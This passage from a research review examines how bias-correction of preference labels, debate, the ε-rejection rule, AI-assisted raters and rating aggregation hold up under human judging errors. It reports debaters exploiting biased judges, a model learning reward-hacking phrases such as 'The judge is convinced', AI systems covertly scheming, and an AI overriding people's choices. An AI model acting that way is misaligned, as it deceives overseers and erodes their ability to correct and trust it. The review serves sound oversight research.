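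Lowering κ equally for all choices wouldn't remove a bias. In the example with reassuring answers, setting κ to 0.5 for every choice would double the reward gap from 0.4 to 0.8, because the formula would treat the same choices as a stronger preference partly hidden by noise.

Which answer gets the higher reward depends on how much weight the sound choices have relative to the biased ones. Suppose three labels favor a biased answer and one favors a sound answer. The sound answer gets the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the κ of each biased label. If κ is 0.95 for the sound label and 0.05 for each biased label, the ratio is 19, so the sound answer gets the higher reward.

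Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a dataset of test cases for cognitive biases. They used 29 biases and reduced each question to two options, one sound and one biased. No human raters took part. In the main experiment, Horter and colleagues simulated raters by marking, for each question, the biased option as preferred three times and the sound option once. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train Mistral 7B, and tested the resulting model on 2,900 new questions.

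| Sound labels to biased labels | Accuracy with standard training (κ = 1) | Accuracy with adjusted κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 42.4 percent. When a quarter of the labels favored the sound option and the rest were biased, standard training greatly amplified the bias, and the model chose the sound option less than 2 percent of the time. Other fixed values of κ did no better, nor did random ones. With the adjusted κ, the model became more accurate than before training, even though most of the labels were wrong. The adjustment also helped a second model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 45.8 to 60.0 percent, and it didn't significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

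The method worked only for biases that the detector, the language model estimating d, could recognize. On the 21 biases where the detector identified the more biased option over 85 percent of the time, the adjusted model's accuracy exceeded that of the model with standard training by more than 80 percentage points. On the four where the detector was right less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point. The overall accuracy of 67.6 percent therefore reflects many biases where the method almost fully succeeded and a few where it barely helped.

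It is unclear what the ratings contributed. When a question has only two options, identifying the biased one also identifies the right answer, so a developer could train directly on the detector's judgments. Real ratings contain information about quality that a bias detector lacks, and the method is meant to keep that information while removing the bias. An experiment in which the labels were mostly wrong by design can't show how well the method does this.

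The detector also needed labeled examples. For each bias, Horter and colleagues used 20 of them to check whether the detector tended to pick the wrong option, and reversed its scores if it did. They also used questions with known answers to choose s and t. When they added noise to the detector's scores, the adjustments still did more good than harm on average, but the researchers measured this from κ values and didn't train new models with the noisier scores.

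Real ratings would be harder to adjust because raters usually compare long answers that differ in many ways, whereas the trained models answered only "A" or "B". A detector may also share the raters' bias. In an earlier comparison, language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers more often than people did, so they might be poor at detecting when a rater has done the same.

Giving a biased choice less weight is also different from correcting it. If all four labels for a question favored the biased option, giving each one a κ of 0.05 would weaken the evidence, but it would still favor the wrong option. A correction would estimate how far the bias had moved the raters and subtract that amount, which could reverse their apparent preference. In the example with reassuring answers, subtracting a bias of 0.8 turns an apparent gap of 0.4 in favor of reassurance into one of 0.4 in favor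 of bluntness. But a developer who overestimated the bias could reverse a genuine preference, whereas lowering κ never counts a rater's choice as a vote for the answer she rejected.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Both approaches overrule some raters, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model decide what people really prefer. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. They also argue that the shortcuts people use to save effort shouldn't pass unexamined into AI systems that many others will rely on.

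This reply is most convincing for errors of logic. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most of them say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Correcting this mistake doesn't override anyone's values, but developers could also check answers to this kind of question without human ratings.

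It is harder to tell whether a rater who prefers a reassuring answer has made a mistake. She may have overrated its accuracy because it made her feel better, or she may be upset and care more about kindness than detail. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 50 prefer the reassuring answer for good reasons, 10 choose it by mistake, and 40 choose the blunt one. Correcting the 10 mistakes would produce a tie. But if a detector flagged all 60 choices of the reassuring answer and gave them almost no weight, the blunt answer would get the higher reward, even though 50 of those choices were not mistakes.

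*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) contrasts the preferences people reveal through their behavior with what they would want if they were rational and informed. It points out that people make bad choices for many reasons, so an AI that follows their behavior may not serve them well. But someone still has to decide what a rational and informed person would want.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests relying on rules that most people accept, such as transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. It argues that an AI that copied people's violations of this rule would imitate their oversights instead of serving their interests. Such rules can correct only some biases. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, transitivity shows that something is wrong but not which choice to change. It also can't detect a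 consistent bias toward longer answers, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer never violates it.

Another option is to compare raters with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in the PRISM dataset where the same person had rated both, and in 136 of those pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater saw a model answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Discounting ratings like these doesn't require anyone else to decide what the right score was.

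Consistency checks can't identify every error, though, because a rater can be consistently biased or can always take "helpful" to mean comforting when the developers meant informative. Discounting inconsistent raters also changes whose values count. In the harmful-content dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent raters were also stricter, so removing the others would make the standard stricter. They say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

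Developers could also ask raters what they would endorse after reflection, but raters' answers may depend on how developers ask. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Raters in a later experiment defended answers they had actually rejected, so their explanations may not reveal what they value either.

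*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research shouldn't treat human preferences as basic. On that view, even if developers corrected perfectly for bias, they still wouldn't have enough to determine how an AI should behave.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against correcting people's choices too readily. If an AI's only goal is to satisfy the preferences it has inferred for a person, and it concludes that she pursues them badly, it can satisfy them better by taking decisions away from her. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include self-determination, so it can't represent a person's interest in making her own choices, including bad ones.

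## Evaluation procedures that tolerate unknown errors

The corrections in the previous section work only for biases that a developer can recognize. Developers can also change how raters reach their judgments, so that an error does less damage wherever it occurs. They can have a second AI system argue against the first, give raters an AI assistant, or combine the answers of several raters.

Any such procedure has to do better than simply accepting the model's answer. People may become more accurate with help and still be less accurate than the model they are checking.

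### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge only has to see that the objection matters and that the reply meets it, even if she would not have thought of passports herself.

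In the terms of persuasion theory, debate gives the receiver, here the judge, a second sender who gains by exposing the first sender's misleading claims. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy in debate is to give true, useful answers. A biased judge may be good enough if she changes her mind once a debater points out her bias. But a judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and reject any explanation of what is wrong with it, in which case training would produce debaters that exploit her.

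Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate improves judges who are above some threshold of ability and makes those below it worse. They call this an intuition, and they didn't know which side people are on. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even a strong judge would fall below it on many of them.

Rhetoric still affects verdicts when there is an opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a bias, such as anchoring, jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically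 significant. About 30 percent of the people who saw a tactic could say which side had used it, and 48 percent of them chose that side, compared with 63 percent of those who couldn't.

The researchers told the debaters to use these tactics, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them. The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which may have made the effect larger. People were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so this gap may come from the stories rather than the order.

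There is some evidence that an opponent makes an AI judge harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that adding an opponent reduced such tricks. When they weakened the judge, one extra rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level the standard judge reached without the extra rebuttal.

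### A judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

If the judge holds a firm misconception, an honest debater may be unable to win. UK AISI has proposed an extra rule for debate that would protect against such errors if they are rare. The rule assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but it doesn't require anyone to know which ones.

The two debaters have different roles. An advocate tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and a challenger tries to refute it. The debate then works as follows:

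1. The challenger chooses a set of questions to reject, which may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions the judge might face.
2. The debaters argue, putting smaller questions to the judge along the way.
3. When the judge answers a question in the rejected set, the challenger may replace her answer with any other.
4. The claim stands only if the advocate wins anyway.

Suppose the judge might face 100 questions, all equally likely, and ε is 3 percent, so the challenger can overrule three answers. The advocate claims that a program is safe to install. Seven of the questions bear on this claim, and the judge answers all seven in the advocate's favor. Whether the claim still holds after the challenger overrules three of those answers depends on how the argument uses them.

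| What the argument needs | Answers the challenger must overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All seven answers | 1 | Claim fails |
| At least six of the seven | 2 | Claim fails |
| A majority of the seven | 4 | Claim stands |
| Any one of the seven | 7 | Claim stands |

The majority argument would also fail if the judge had answered even one of the seven questions against the advocate, because the challenger could overrule three of the six favorable answers and leave only three of the seven.

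The rule blocks false claims because it lets the challenger correct the judge. Suppose the program is unsafe, and the argument would fail if the judge answered every question correctly. By assumption, she is wrong on at most three questions. The challenger can replace those wrong answers, so the claim fails. Some true claims fail as well, because the challenger can also replace correct answers. UK AISI showed that if both debaters can reason without limit, the advocate can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

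The errors don't have to be independent. If one misconception causes three wrong answers, the challenger can overrule them as easily as three unrelated errors. But a misconception that affected all seven answers would violate the assumption, because the judge would then be wrong on 7 percent of the questions.

In practice, a list of rejected questions would be too long to write down. UK AISI suggests freezing a copy of the challenger at the start and asking it whether it rejects each question as it comes up. Developers would reset the copy every time so that its answers couldn't depend on earlier ones, and test it on sample questions to make sure it didn't reject too many. However, the copy would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

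### Which questions count toward ε

The main difficulty is that training may steer debates toward questions the judge gets wrong. If she is wrong on 1 percent of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters draw half of their questions from that 1 percent, she will be wrong on half of the questions she gets.

The challenger can correct only one error in 50 if it may reject 1 percent of the questions that come up in debates, but it can correct every error if it may reject 1 percent of ordinary questions. The second rule would also let it reject any other 1 percent of ordinary questions that happened to decide a debate, so many true claims might fail.

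UK AISI concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the judge is reliable on those questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the assumptions required by its argument for the safety of debate.

Commenters on the proposal also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answer. A reply suggested giving some of the questions to teams with more expertise and time, then comparing their answers with the judge's. This works only if developers know which questions to sample, and it would miss any error that the teams share with the judge. The reply also suggested raising ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. This would set ε near the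 most cautious value that still allows progress, which may have little to do with how often the judge is wrong.

The commenter also doubted whether any interesting claim could survive. They imagined a debate about one computer program, with a judge who can say whether any given program will eventually stop. Questions that bear on that one program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so the challenger could reject the judge's answers to all the relevant ones. The same thing happens in the example above if the judge might face a million questions instead of 100. Three percent of a million is 30,000, so the challenger can overrule all seven answers.

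This objection assumes that the challenger sees the claim before choosing what to reject, as in the version with a frozen copy. A usable rule would have to limit rejections among the questions relevant to a claim, which again requires knowing how reliable the judge is on those questions.

### Two-sided arguments and one-sided advice

Nobody seems to have tested the ε rule on people, but several experiments have tested ordinary debate. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), some with human judges and some with AI judges. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment,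 many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues add that Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

Such an adviser is easy to beat because someone who always believed it would be right half the time, whereas a model that gives its own best answer is often right much more than that. In the experiments by Khan and Michael, the debaters could also read a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues report that, without this advantage, Kenton's team found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

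In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly only 58 percent of the time. Five other commercial models, all weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks, answered 85 to 93 percent of the questions correctly before seeing any debate. A developer would therefore have gotten far more accurate labels from one of these models than from people who had read a debate.

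The people were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because many of them started out misinformed, while the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. But Rahman and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction on COVID-19 claims. After debates, AI judges given human personas were right 78.5 percent of the time, and people were right 70.1 percent of the time.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

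Another research agenda, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, is about how to organize raters' work so that a model still learns to produce good outputs when the raters make systematic errors and know less than it does. One question is whether raters tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically, on which the agenda cites Bridgers and colleagues (2024). Another is whether people can learn how long to spend on each judgment, since very easy and very hard choices should both be made quickly.

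*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI assistance for human raters on fact-checking, a task on which AI raters were more accurate than people. Human raters with an AI assistant did better than those without one, but not better than the AI alone. The only method that did better than both combined human and AI ratings, using the AI's confidence to choose which rating to count.

Later results on a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Raters judged whether an AI had been deceptive, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, or whether a factual answer was correct. At least three people answered each question, and the study used their most common answer.

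Without help, these groups were right 62.5 percent of the time, and the model Sonnet was right 65.3 percent. But the groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78 percent of the time.

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping raters. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

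| Help given to raters | Raters' accuracy | Accuracy of the AI alone | Raters' accuracy when that AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 36.7% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 65.3% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 63.4% | 36.2% |
| Question divided by Gemini | 64.5% | 63.4% | 21.8% |

When the question was divided, raters were about one point more accurate than Gemini but less accurate than Sonnet. With either kind of help, raters were much less likely to be right where the AI was wrong, but this was wholly or partly offset by their being right more often where the AI was right. This trade-off is bad for training because a rater who approves a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

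Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, raters who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a dataset about deception and 16 percent on one about values. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. In the other condition, Gemini often left raters little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 percent of the parts. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove the help caused these differences.

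They also tested rules that chose between the human and AI answers, mostly based on each side's confidence. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. The success on fact-checking may therefore depend on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy on that task.

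### Confidence, voting and discussion

UK AISI also asks whether developers could improve training by weighting ratings by confidence, pooling several raters' answers, or letting raters talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all three with people who had read debates, but didn't train a model on the results.

The judges were more accurate when they were more confident. They were right 61 percent of the time overall, and 74 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 percent and left 28 percent of the judgments. A developer who used only confident judgments would have more accurate labels but fewer of them, and might have almost none for the hardest questions.

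Voting by confidence keeps all the judgments but gives more weight to the more confident ones. If two judges choose answer A with a confidence of 40 each and a third chooses B with 90, B wins. After reading a debate, groups that voted this way were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for simple majority votes. Individual judges were right 61 percent of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement over their initial answers came from the debate rather than the voting. All of these figures are well below the 85 to 93 percent that the AI models achieved alone.

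Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. When people talked in small groups after a debate, their accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent. In groups of one person and two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which could easily be chance.

Experiments with panels of AI judges suggest why discussion can fail. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. Judges were following the majority whether or not it was right. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion did help panels of seven that combined different models and personas, raising accuracy from 58 to 64 percent.

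Pooling also does little when the judges make the same mistakes, as earlier measurements of AI judges showed. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten possible three-judge panels from five AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent, so a developer would have tripled the cost for almost no gain. When the judges debated instead of voting, they did worse than the best judge in the debate.

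### Evidence that shares an assumption

People can judge every piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem about plans to have AI systems do safety research on their successors. Researchers would have to combine many results into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

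In one example, ten papers each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To see how much this shared theory can matter, suppose that reviewers start with a 50 percent probability of scheming and that each paper's results are twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.1 percent.

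Now suppose that, after reading the papers, the reviewers still see a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability stays at 50 percent. The correct estimate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

This is about 50 times the first estimate, even though no individual paper contains a mistake. A reviewer who missed the connection would make the same error as the judge who counted copies of a message as separate evidence.

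Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no good way to handle this. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument. If every step is correct, the conclusion follows, so the judge only has to check a step that the debaters dispute. But in a safety estimate, the answer to each smaller question is a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on how their errors are related. A challenger who examined the ten papers one at a time would find nothing to refute.

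The challenger could instead point out the shared theory. But the judge would have to decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how much of the evidence depends on it, and people may be systematically bad at such judgments. Some connections are also hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be related even if no two of them are correlated, and that a new ability in the AI system could undermine many papers at once.

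The ε rule doesn't solve this problem either. It allows for related errors in the judge's answers, but it assumes that the argument's conclusion will be right if those answers are correct, which isn't always true here.

Relying on fewer papers would make the connections easier to trace, but an AI system that chose the papers could make mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers could score these studies by how well a separate AI can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to review, but a good score would show only that the new studies match the old conclusions, including any that rest on a mistaken assumption.
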